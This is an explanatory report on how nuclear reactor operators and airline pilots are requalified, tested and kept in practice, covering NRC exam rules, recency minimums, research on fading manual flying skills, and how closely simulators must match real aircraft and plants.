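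The major transient comes next. A tube breaks inside a steam generator, and radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam system. The crew shuts down the reactor and begins the emergency procedures. The emergency cooling pumps fail to start automatically, so an operator has to notice and start them by hand. The crew then works out which steam generator is damaged and tries to isolate it, but one of its valves will not close from the control room, so they have to stop the leak another way.

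Starting the pumps and isolating the steam generator are the two critical tasks in this example. A critical task is essential to safety, so a crew that misses one can fail even if it handles everything else well. The scenario designer must decide beforehand which tasks are critical and what counts as doing them properly. Inspectors treat it as a flaw if the guide labels a minor task critical or leaves a critical one unlabeled.

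The plant's evaluators grade both the crew and each member. An operator who misreads a procedure might fail even if a colleague catches the mistake and the crew passes. A crew of competent operators can also do badly, for instance if nobody tells the supervisor that a pump has stopped. When NRC inspectors watch a test, they look at how clearly the crew communicates, whether it deals with the most important alarms first, and how well the supervisor directs the work. They also look at whether the crew acts in time and in the safe direction. Then they compare their own pass and fail decisions with those of the plant's evaluators.

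### Retraining after a failure

Under Part 55, if an operator fails requalification, the NRC may require them to complete more training, and to prove they completed it, before returning to licensed duties. Inspectors check what the plant did after each failure, including whether the operator or crew retrained and then passed another exam.

The new exam has to match the part that the operator or crew failed. Someone who failed the written exam answers at least 30 questions, and a crew that failed its scenarios normally faces at least two more. If the plant reuses the original scenarios, it must alter every event enough to require a different course of action, because operators could otherwise pass by remembering what they should have done the first time. An individual who failed during a crew scenario may, in suitable cases, be retested on one or more short tasks instead.

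### Exam security

A plant usually tests its crews in successive weeks, so later crews could learn from earlier ones what to expect. This would especially spoil a test of diagnosis, because a crew that knows a steam generator tube is about to break doesn't have to work out why the radiation alarm is sounding.

Section 55.49 of the regulations forbids operators and plants from doing anything that compromises a test. A test counts as compromised if any activity affected how fairly and consistently it was run, or would have done so if nobody had detected it. Intent does not matter, so an instructor can break the rule by carelessly leaving a scenario guide on a desk.

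Plants can reuse questions, tasks and scenario events from earlier in the same round of training, but these must make up less than half of any week's tests. Plants must also lock the simulator or otherwise control access to it, and keep operators who have finished a test item away from those who have yet to take it. Operators who help write or run the tests must not be given the same items in their own tests. These measures limit leaks, but a crew tested in the fifth week may still have heard about some of the events it faces.

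The rules are stricter for initial licensing exams. Plants may not reuse tasks or scenarios from those exams, even the next day and even if the candidates have signed a confidentiality agreement, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025). One plant asked whether a locked exam room also needed a solid ceiling. The NRC replied that exam writers should probably lock the papers in a cabinet at night if somebody could climb over the wall through the ceiling tiles unnoticed.

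### Why the NRC stopped testing every operator

After the 1987 rule took effect, NRC examiners began testing operators and found that their tests largely repeated work the plants already did. By fiscal 1991, the pass rate had also risen from 83 to 91 percent for individual operators and from 81 to 90 percent for the plants' programmes. The NRC had judged 10 of the first 79 programmes unsatisfactory, but only 6 of the next 120.

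In late 1991 the NRC tried a new form of exam in which its examiners and the plants' evaluators graded the same crews independently. The NRC reported that the results agreed, though it gave no figures, and that the plants' evaluators were competent and aggressive in finding weaknesses. The evaluators had an unusually strong reason to be strict, because the NRC was grading the same crews.

The NRC also argued for changing its approach because, in its experience, poor operator performance generally resulted from weaknesses in how the plant ran its programme. An inspector can help every operator at the plant by finding a weakness that might remain if an examiner simply failed one operator.

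The exams had also disrupted crews. According to one industry comment, plants commonly formed special crews of people whose six years were nearly up, so that they could take the NRC's exam together. The NRC was therefore testing crews that did not normally work together.

In 1994 the NRC stopped requiring operators to pass one of its own exams to renew a licence. Of the 42 public comments on the proposal, 36 supported it. The state of Vermont objected that the NRC had discovered an unsatisfactory programme at the Vermont Yankee plant only because of the existing rule. The NRC answered that its new inspections, in which examiners would grade some tests in parallel with the plant, would have revealed the same problems. Illinois doubted that plants would maintain their standards without regular independent tests, and proposed that all operators sit such a test every six years in addition to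 the inspections.

Illinois had a good point, because the NRC's evidence came from years in which every plant expected the NRC to test its operators. That evidence could not show how plants would behave once the testing stopped. The NRC kept the power to run an exam itself if it loses confidence in a plant's own, which gives plants some reason to keep theirs strict.

### What inspectors check now

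After each round of requalification exams, the NRC collects the results from the plant and calculates separate failure rates for individuals and crews. A rate above 20 percent counts as a performance deficiency, although usually not as a violation of the regulations. If the rate is 50 percent or more, the NRC may inspect the plant's training more fully. The FAA also uses the 20 percent figure for early flight checks at an airline's training base.

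The crew threshold is fairly lenient at a plant with few crews. If one crew in five fails, the 20 percent failure rate does not exceed the limit. A low failure rate is also weak evidence of skill if the tests are easy, which is probably why inspectors examine the tests as well as the results.

Every two years, at least two inspectors spend about a week at the plant and do more work from their offices. The NRC budgets 96 hours for this inspection, give or take 15. The inspectors review at least one complete written exam, 10 short tasks and four scenarios. They look for questions that are too easy, answer choices that nobody would believe, and tasks without clear standards. If more than 20 percent of the items of one kind are flawed, that may count as a deficiency. The NRC may run its own exam if both the written exam and the operating test have serious problems, or after a confirmed breach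 of exam security.

Inspectors also watch real work, usually four times a year at each site. They choose busy or risky periods, such as startups and refuelling, so they probably learn more about how people handle difficult work than an airline examiner does from an uneventful flight.

The fiscal 1991 pass rates are too old to show how operators perform today. The NRC also ran the exams behind them, so the rates would not be directly comparable with results from the tests that plants now write and grade themselves.

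Britain relies even more on the plants to oversee their own operators. The company that holds the site licence must appoint suitably qualified people to control operations that affect safety. The regulator inspects the company's arrangements for doing so but does not license individual control-room operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, recommends a systematic approach to training much like the American one.

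### New rules for new reactors

The NRC approved a separate set of rules, Part 53, in March 2026. According to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*, it offers companies a voluntary alternative route to a licence for commercial reactors and more freedom to propose how they will meet safety requirements.

Operators at these plants will also have requalification programmes of at most 24 months, based on the systems approach to training. But the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* (2026) lists no faults to practise and requires no separate annual operating test. The plant proposes its own exam methods and passing standards for the NRC to approve, and each operator must take a complete exam at least every 24 months. Having no set list makes sense for new designs, since one written mainly for water-cooled reactors may leave out their most important faults. But without an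 annual test, operators could go twice as long between graded tests, so a loss of skill could go unnoticed for longer.

Part 53 is more explicit about failure. An operator who fails or does not finish the exam must stop performing licensed duties until they complete any necessary retraining and pass a new exam.

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, may bring changes for existing plants. It required the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. In March 2026, officials said they were on target to meet the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026). But the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that by September the NRC expected to finish many of the rules in 2027.

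Most of this work does not concern operator training. Between the order and July 2026, the NRC amended Part 55 only once, to set an expiry date for a section on legal interpretations. Its largest proposal on reactor licensing, published that month, would amend eight other parts of the regulations but not Part 55. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes the proposal's 17 main provisions, none of which deals with operator training.

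NRC slides list a revised Part 55 under a rule called Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight. The NRC planned to publish the proposed rule in mid-September 2026 and the final rule on 31 March 2027. This is probably the overhaul of licensing and oversight that the NRC announced on 11 September, which would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. In *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, Hale (2026) reports that the NRC wants to remove outdated requirements, allow more flexibility and base more of its rules on risk. The rule might therefore bring Part 55 closer to Part 53, but until a final rule takes effect, operators at existing plants still have to pass an operating test every year.

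## Minimum practice on the job between simulator sessions

A pilot or reactor operator who passes every simulator check can still lose the right to work by doing too little of the job. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. A reactor operator must work seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Both minimums are low, but the pilot rule counts specific maneuvers while the operator rule counts time on shift.

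### What the minimums count

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section for airlines requires pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings within the preceding 90 days in the type of aircraft they are going to fly. They can also make them in an approved simulator if qualified people fill the other crew seats and nobody uses the controls that reset the aircraft to the start of an approach.

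A pilot who has not done the minimum practice must make three more takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. These must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, an instrument approach to the lowest minimum the airline may use, and a landing to a full stop. The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient, or asks for more manoeuvres first. The pilot can also do all of this in a simulator.

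Pilots who make several short flights a day easily meet the minimum for recent landings. The minimum matters more to relief pilots on long international flights, who may do most of their work in cruise. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes renewing landing recency in the simulator as a routine chore for them, so a relief pilot can stay current for months without landing a real aircraft.

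The rule also doesn't specify how the pilot must fly. As written, a landing counts even if the autopilot flew the approach until shortly before touchdown, and a poor landing counts as much as a good one. Navigating and diagnosing faults do not count. The corresponding rule for smaller operators, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualifications* section, counts a captain's takeoffs and landings only if the captain made them as "sole manipulator of the flight controls", a phrase missing from the airline rule.

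Under the licensing rules in the eCFR, reactor operators must work at least 56 or 60 hours on shift each quarter, or about a week and a half of full-time work. During those hours, they must fill a crew position that requires a licence, carry out its duties and be responsible for them. Time spent watching a colleague or training in the simulator does not count.

An operator who misses the minimum must work at least 40 hours in the position under another operator's direction before returning to duty. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers. After three months in an office, an operator may still know how to respond to a leak but not which pump is out for repair, which the tour and handovers can reveal. The pilots' rule has no similar requirement, perhaps because aircraft of the same type differ little.

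A reactor operator can meet the quarterly shift minimum without once changing the reactor's power, because a plant can run at steady power for a whole quarter. Requalification partly makes up for this with a list of operations to practise, but operators can do many of them in the simulator, and senior operators get credit for directing someone else who does them.

The rule also counts shifts by calendar quarter. Read literally, it allows an operator to work five shifts in the first week of January and five in the last week of June, meeting the minimum in both quarters despite more than five months away from the controls. Pilots cannot do this, because their practice is counted over the 90 days before each flight.

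### Which skills fade

Research on pilots suggests that the landing minimum covers the kind of skill that lasts best. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up well if people had learned them thoroughly. Their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the aircraft's position got much worse.

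In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether the same is true of pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. They tested 16 volunteers from US airlines in a Boeing 747 simulator, where a second pilot followed each volunteer's instructions but offered no advice. The volunteers averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised after switching off both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

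The pilots controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand. While arriving at the airport without the autopilot or flight director, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses and missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. With the autopilot on, they missed one altitude. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. According to the paper's table, they then missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it (the paper's text reverses these two conditions).

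The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, and only one finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Nearly all of them still knew how to use the equipment and could tune the beacon, but they had trouble working out where they were and what came next.

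Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of faults and made some instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but the five who did not check the other altimeters all left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Pilots who said their airline's recurrent training sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

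About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep these skills by actively following what the automation is doing. That may be right, but tiredness could also explain the correlation, since a tired pilot would daydream more and make more mistakes. The sample of 16 pilots is also too small to estimate the correlation precisely.

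The study also does not show how fast skills decline, because it tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that still navigated without the computer. Navigation may also just be harder than holding an altitude. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) calculates how often pilots should train from a 30 percent decline in cognitive skill over four months and attributes that figure to Casner and colleagues, but their paper does not report it.

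### Recent practice and total experience

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, a doctoral thesis, Ebbatson (2009) had airline pilots fly a difficult approach by hand, with one engine out and a shifting crosswind. An examiner judged that a significant proportion flew poorly. How well the pilots flew depended more on how much they had flown by hand recently than over the longer term. Recent hand flying was clearly linked to control of airspeed, a factor in many accidents involving poor manual flying.

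Pilots have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, though, and those who fly well by hand may do it more often because they enjoy it. In that case, their skill would lead them to practice more, rather than the other way round.

That explanation works less well for long-haul pilots, who make few landings mainly because their flights are long. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 pilots whom a European airline had picked at random, so confident pilots could not volunteer themselves. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed about eight minutes before landing, and the pilots had to continue by hand in rain and gusty wind. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) gives the averages for each group.

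| Group | Pilots | Age | Total flight hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30.1 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36.4 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43.0 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 49.8 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than did total flight hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

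At the rates in the table, the long-haul pilots would make about 7 to 10 landings in 90 days, more than twice the American minimum. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains broke the licensing limits for staying on the approach path, as did two of the first officers. Evidently, a pilot can far exceed the minimum in a rule like the American one and still fly an approach that would fail a licence test.

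This is compatible with what Casner and colleagues found, because they counted only large errors, such as letting a needle reach the end of its scale. A pilot may fly noticeably less accurately without making an error that large.

The comparison still cannot prove that lack of practice caused the difference. All the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and all the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the study did not compare pilots who flew the same aircraft and had different amounts of practice. Long-haul pilots were also older on average. In the comparison of 57 pilots, the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying in their latest simulator sessions, while the captains had worked more on decisions, so some of the gap may come from simulator practice rather than flying on the job.

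A better test would be to randomly assign some pilots to extra hand flying and compare them, before and after, with colleagues who fly the same aircraft. Until someone does that, the best reason to believe recent practice matters is that Ebbatson and Haslbeck found the same pattern using different designs, whose weaknesses only partly overlap.

### Encouraging hand flying and measuring it

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand, and had not checked whether the alert had led airlines to give them more opportunities to do so. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines and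 interviewed FAA officials.

The FAA estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time in flight. But this is an average, and some pilots may almost never fly by hand. Those pilots most need to practise. The auditors also expected pilots to have fewer chances to fly by hand, partly because the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automation. Hand flying could therefore have become rarer after the alert without the FAA noticing.

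Pilots' monitoring of the automation was no easier to assess. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned it, and FAA inspectors told the auditors they knew no way to judge it other than listening for the pilots' callouts. If Casner and colleagues are right that pilots keep their navigation skills by following what the automation does, monitoring is the practice that most needs measuring.

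In 2017 the FAA issued another alert, which according to Leonidov recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), Advisory Circular 120-123, holds each pilot responsible for being fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand. It recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights and regularly review their policies against training results and operational data. Such reviews come closer to measurement, but the circular is not binding. As of December 2025, Leonidov found no rule specifically requiring pilots to practise manual flying more often than their annual checks.

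The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is also cautious about manual flying, and recommended in an updated bulletin of June 2025 that pilots assess the risk before doing it, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Ebbatson describes a case that supports this caution. An Airbus A321 crew chose to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They set up the flight director wrongly, got slightly too high and then let the speed drop too far, and the tail struck the runway. Investigators judged the pilot's manual skill inadequate. The pilots who most need practice are also the most likely to make such mistakes while practising, which is an argument for starting them in the simulator.

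Halldale's article reports a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (it gives both numbers). Thirty percent admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand. Respondents also said that many airlines discourage or forbid manual practice on ordinary flights, and that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. The sample is small and managers may not know what their pilots do, but the answers are disappointing after more than a decade of official encouragement to practise.

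Some respondents said pilots avoid flying by hand because airlines check recorded flight data for departures from normal limits, and pilots are afraid of being flagged. But airlines can also use the data to find problems that nobody has reported. At one airline outside Europe, 25 to 30 percent of pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, although the landings did not necessarily look bad. If an airline promised not to hold small deviations against its pilots, they might practise more, and the data might better reflect how they fly.

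Counting practice would at least show whether encouragement works. An airline, or a laboratory that set its overseers a minimum volume of unaided checking, would still have to test whether the people who met the minimum could do the work, because their own opinion is a poor guide. In a study of 30 US airline pilots published by the Flight Safety Foundation, researchers compared the pilots' views of their instrument flying with their first-look grades. The pilots overestimated their skill. Their average grades ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs, on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard.

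## How closely a simulator must match the real system

Regulators accept simulators in place of the real aircraft or plant for most training and testing, and they specify how closely a simulator must match the real system. A close match is expensive, and researchers have argued for decades about how much of that closeness helps people learn.

### Three kinds of fidelity

Physical fidelity is the easiest kind to see. In a cockpit simulator, the landing-gear lever is in its usual place and takes the usual effort to move. In a control-room simulator, each alarm has the same label and position as in the plant, so operators know where to look.

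Functional fidelity is how closely a simulator behaves like the real system. When an engine fails on takeoff, a simulated aircraft should swing towards the dead engine as fast as a real one would, and the same amount of rudder should straighten it. When a relief valve sticks open in a simulated plant, the pressurizer level should rise while the pressure falls, as they did at Three Mile Island.

Psychological fidelity is how closely the thinking a session demands matches the thinking the real job demands. Two pilots whose airspeed readings disagree have to find out which reading is wrong while flying the aircraft and answering the radio. A control-room crew facing a dozen alarms has to decide which fault caused the others and who will deal with it.

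A simulator can match the real system in some ways but not others. *Flight Simulation Scenarios for Commercial Pilot Training and Crew State Monitoring* (Comstock, Prinzel and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA simulator with displays like those of a Boeing 787, the flight behaviour of a Boeing 757, and sidesticks, which neither aircraft has. Thirteen airline crews flew a complete flight in it, with early failures that complicated later decisions. Of the pilots who returned a questionnaire, 82 percent rated the scenario very good or excellent, and 68 percent thought it better than those at their own airlines. One rated it only fair because of the unfamiliar displays and controls. Pilots can enjoy a session without learning much from it, so these opinions don't show that the training worked.

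A year later, the researchers flew the scenario again with a member of their team as first officer. They found the problem-solving much less realistic than with a real crew. Their colleague knew which failures were coming and had to help the captain without helping too much.

### The FAA's simulator levels

Part 60 of the federal aviation regulations divides full flight simulators into four levels, from A to D. The FAA's *14CFR60 Searchable Version* describes the differences between them.

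| Feature | Levels A and B | Levels C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin movement | At least 3 kinds: pitch, roll, and up and down | All 6 kinds, adding yaw, side to side, and forward and back |
| Maximum delay compared with the aircraft | 300 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds for motion and instruments, 120 for the outside view |
| Outside view | 45 degrees wide and 30 high for each pilot | 176 degrees wide and 36 high |
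| Required scenes | Night | Night, dusk and daylight |
| Effects of ice on the aircraft | Not required | Required |
| Training in full stalls | Not permitted | Permitted if the simulator meets extra standards |

A Level B simulator adds a model of how the aircraft behaves on and near the ground, which Level A mostly lacks. Level D mainly adds detail to Level C, reproducing cockpit noise at the right loudness and vibrations that the builder can compare with recordings from the aircraft.

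At every level, the flight deck must be a replica of the real one, including any circuit breakers that affect a procedure. This requirement has sensible limits; for example, the fire axe need only be a silhouette.

Part 60 also covers upkeep, with sections on inspections, a log of faults, training on a simulator with broken components, and the automatic loss of a simulator's approval (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012).

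### Keeping a plant simulator accurate

The NRC has no similar set of levels, because it compares each plant-referenced simulator with one particular plant. Under 10 CFR 55.46, *Simulation facilities*, the simulator must respond as the plant would be expected to in normal operation, disturbances and accidents. It must also be good enough for operators to practise every operation and fault on the NRC's list that applies to their plant.

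A nuclear plant must keep testing its simulator for as long as the simulator is in use, correct any discrepancies, and keep each set of results for four years or until newer ones replace them. Before an operating test or an inspection of the requalification programme, the plant must let the NRC see any uncorrected failures. According to NRC slides, inspectors also check that the plant prioritises fixes by their importance for safety.

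One reason to keep testing a simulator is that refuelling changes how the reactor responds, so a simulator that was accurate last year may now be slightly wrong. Licence applicants must show that they can change the reactor's power. If they do this in the simulator, its models must match the plant's most recent load of fuel.

Until 1987, the NRC held that simulator experience was not necessarily equivalent to plant experience. Few plants had their own simulators, and the technology was uncertain. The NRC's 1987 rules required applicants to make five significant changes to the reactor's power in the real plant. By 2001, the NRC had enough confidence in simulators to let applicants make these changes in a simulator instead, according to its Federal Register notice. It also stopped requiring plants to submit test reports every four years, because it had found the reports of little value.

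The technical detail comes from an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5. Under the 1985 edition, plants tested each part of the simulator's software separately and in full. The 1998 edition moved towards running whole training scenarios and checking that the simulator behaves properly throughout. This makes the test more relevant to training, but an error could go undetected in a part of the model that no scenario uses.

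In April 2026, the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) proposed to endorse the 2018 edition of the standard. The draft would be the fifth revision of Regulatory Guide 1.149, which describes methods the NRC accepts, and plants would generally not have to follow it. The proposal came six and a half years after the American National Standards Institute approved the 2018 edition in October 2019, but such a delay does little harm when the machinery lasts for decades.

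Engineers can compare a simulated pump failure with a recording of a real one, but few plants have had a severe accident to record. For the later stages of an emergency, NRC guidance allows a weaker test when neither recordings nor predictions are available. Experts confirm that the important readings move in the expected direction, that every expected alarm and automatic action occurs, and that no unexpected alarm appears. A simulator could pass this test even if its water level fell at half the real speed, which might lead a crew to overestimate how much time it has.

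Simulators for new reactor designs have even less to be compared with. The NRC recorded that the owners of AP1000 reactors under construction at two American sites had to ask for special approval to examine operators on their simulators, which did not yet meet the requirements for a plant-referenced simulator. Under the new Part 53 rules, the simulator for some reactors can match the planned first load of fuel until the real fuel is in place. Owners of these reactors must also correct discrepancies promptly or justify leaving them, according to the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*.

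### Whether motion helps pilots learn

The most thorough research on fidelity concerns the motion platform, a set of six powered legs that tilt and shake the whole cabin to imitate the aircraft's movement. Platforms are expensive, and because each leg has about five feet of travel, they can reproduce only the beginning of most movements.

In the 1990s the FAA and the Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, began to examine whether each simulator requirement improved training. Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and colleagues (2009) explain in *Effects of Visual, Seat, and Platform Motion During Flight Simulator Air Transport* that decades of earlier research had failed to show that pilots who trained in simulators with motion flew better afterwards. The programme's three experiments used manoeuvres in which pilots might feel a sudden disturbance before they saw it, since motion seemed most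 likely to help there.

The first experiment used regional airline captains and a Level C simulator of a turboprop aircraft. Some captains flew with motion and some without, and then all flew with it. The differences between the groups were small, and the researchers judged that none mattered in practice. However, after an engine failure, the platform produced much less sideways acceleration than the real aircraft would have. Data from eight other approved simulators suggested that this was typical. The experiment was therefore a fair test of the motion that airlines were paying for, though it could show little about the effect of better motion.

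The researchers then improved the sideways motion of a Boeing 747-400 simulator and repeated the experiment. In *The Effects of Enhanced Hexapod Motion on Airline Pilot Recurrent Training*, Go, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 20 pilots to fly with the motion platform on and 20 to fly with it off. Each pilot flew two takeoffs with an engine failure and two difficult landings on three engines, then practised each manoeuvre three times with feedback on their accuracy. Both groups then flew all four manoeuvres again with the platform on, as a stand-in for the real aircraft.

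The researchers did not tell the pilots that the experiment was about motion. When the motion platform was meant to be off, staff still raised the boarding bridge and started the platform, then faded out its movement. Many pilots never noticed that the motion had stopped, or noticed only after several manoeuvres.

Pilots who trained with simulator motion and pilots who trained without it both improved with practice, and the two groups completed about the same share of manoeuvres successfully. After one kind of engine failure, the pilots with motion reached for the rudder pedal up to half a second sooner, though they flew no more accurately. The other group reacted just as quickly once they had motion, so they evidently did not need to have trained with motion to make use of it.

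On one of the landings, the pilots trained without motion did better. Their distance from the runway's centre line varied by 0.36 dots on the instrument's scale, compared with 0.55 for the motion group, and their heading varied by 2.84 degrees, compared with 3.77. The difference was there before training and remained when both groups had motion, so the group trained without motion may have had slightly better pilots, and the result doesn't show that motion makes training worse.

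A third experiment tested newly hired pilots in a Boeing 717 simulator, in case experienced pilots had done well without motion only because they already knew how an aircraft moves. Again there was a hint of faster pedal reactions with motion, but it disappeared when all the pilots had motion. In *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots*, Bürki-Cohen and Go summarize the two earlier experiments as showing that motion had a minimal effect on evaluation and no benefit for training.

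Some critics objected that the researchers never tested the pilots in an aircraft. Cutting engines on a real 747 at takeoff would have been dangerous, and the weather would have varied from pilot to pilot. But if motion platforms in general imitate flight poorly, a pilot's success on one is limited evidence that the pilot would do well in the air. The results had some influence on regulation. The FAA had planned tighter motion standards in Part 60, but removed the minimum requirements for how far and how fast a platform must move after the industry questioned their effect on training.

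The experiments were also too small to detect a slight benefit. A simple comparison of two groups of 20 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between their averages only if that difference is large, about 0.9 times the typical spread among individuals (a Cohen's d of 0.9). Measuring each pilot several times helps, but probably not enough to reveal a small effect.

Combining experiments is one way round this. A 2005 meta-analysis of seven experiments found a d of 0.16 in favour of motion, which AVweb's *Simulator Training* describes as slight and statistically insignificant. A single experiment would need about 600 pilots in each group to detect an effect that small reliably. In a more comprehensive meta-analysis in 2012, De Winter, Dodou and Mulder concluded that motion is more useful to beginners learning to handle outside disturbances than to experienced pilots practising familiar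 manoeuvres. If so, airlines could most easily do without motion in recurrent training.

Comstock and colleagues found a much larger effect of motion, but on reaction time rather than learning. Soon after takeoff, the simulated aircraft hit another aircraft's wake and rolled. The 13 pilots in the first NASA study, who had simulator motion, took an average of 1.83 seconds to make a substantial correction. The 12 in the second, who had none, averaged 2.88 seconds (d = 0.85). The comparison was unplanned, and the studies differed in other ways, including who sat in the other seat. But the faster reactions with motion fit the pedal results in the Volpe experiments.

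Even inaccurate motion may alert a pilot. In earlier work that Comstock and colleagues describe, people responded faster to a change in pitch when the simulator moved, even if it tilted the wrong way. A moving simulator can therefore make pilots react faster without teaching them how the aircraft feels. This matters more for tests than for practice, because an examiner who grades reactions in a fixed simulator may underestimate how quickly a pilot would react in the air.

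O'Malley et al. (2016) cite several studies in which pilots preferred simulators with motion. But Bürki-Cohen and colleagues found no marked preference in the Volpe experiments, where pilots did not know what was being compared. Some of the usual preference may come from knowing that real aircraft move, so asking trainees which simulator is more realistic is a poor way to choose one.

### Cheap simulators and costly ones

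A European manufacturer of turboprop aircraft used the Volpe results to design a trainer with no motion platform. It uses the same aircraft data as a Level D simulator, but creates the sensation of movement with a wide outside view, electric jacks under the seat and vibration from loudspeakers. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues report that six pilots, and later 16 more, qualified on the aircraft after training in the device. Instructors said the first six flew the real aircraft about as well as typical trainees. All six worked for the French aviation authority, which was deciding whether to approve the device, so their success is encouraging but not a strict test.

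In *It Is Not How Much You Have but How You Use It* (1998), Salas, Bowers and Rhodenizer argued that aviation was paying too much attention to realism. In their view, a realistic simulator is only a place to practise, and people learn from well-designed scenarios, measurement of their performance and good feedback. An airline that buys a better simulator but keeps the same exercises may get very little for its money.

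Medicine allows a more direct comparison, because a teacher can often choose between a costly computerised mannequin and a simple model. In 2012 Norman, Dore and Grierson reviewed studies that compared the two for skills such as listening to the heart, basic surgery and resuscitation. Students who used either kind did better than those who had no such training. The costly simulators had an average advantage over the simple models of only 1 or 2 percent, and in nearly all the studies the difference was not statistically significant.

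These students were mostly learning the basics. A simple model may be enough for learning to tie a knot, but a surgeon preparing for a rare complication may need one that bleeds realistically. Several of the studies were also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. Still, anyone proposing an expensive simulator should be able to say which part of the task a cheaper one fails to reproduce accurately.

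Overseers of automated research mostly read code, data and write-ups on a screen, so copying the look of their workplace would cost almost nothing. Making the agents' work, and the mistakes in it, behave like the real thing would be difficult and expensive.

### Why stall training needs accurate behaviour

For some tasks, an inaccurate simulator can teach the wrong response. A stalled airliner may roll without warning, respond weakly to its controls and behave differently from one stall to the next. A pilot who has practised only in a simulator that stays level and responds promptly may expect a quick, smooth recovery and react badly when the real aircraft does something else.

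Before 2016, the FAA's tests for approving simulators covered the speed at which a stall began, but little of how the aircraft handled after the stall warning. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) concludes that poor fidelity, or a simulator's inability to reproduce certain tasks, may have contributed to several airline accidents.

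Since then, a simulator used for full stalls has had to model the aircraft to at least 10 degrees beyond the angle at which its wing stalls. It must reproduce any loss of stability, weakening of the controls, buffeting and apparent randomness that the real aircraft shows. A pilot with suitable experience must also judge whether the simulated stall is right, partly because flight-test data may be scarce.

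CAE, a simulator manufacturer, questioned the requirement to model angles of attack up to 10 degrees beyond the stall. It argued that a pilot who recovers properly reduces the angle straight away, so the simulator would never need to go that far. The FAA kept the requirement because pilots don't always recover properly. In the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, the angle peaked at about 27 degrees, about 13 degrees beyond the stall, after the pilot had repeatedly moved the controls the wrong way. Trainees make such mistakes too, and they need a simulator that shows them realistic consequences.

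Under this rule, the FAA also generally forbids instructors from making the simulator's controls temporarily less effective while the pilot is flying. An instructor might do this to put the aircraft into a steep bank that the trainee cannot prevent, but the trainee would then be learning to handle an aircraft that responds differently from the real one.

During upset training, a display also shows the instructor when the simulated aircraft has gone beyond the conditions covered by good data. The simulator keeps running and may look just as convincing, so without the display nobody in the cabin could tell that its behaviour had become guesswork.

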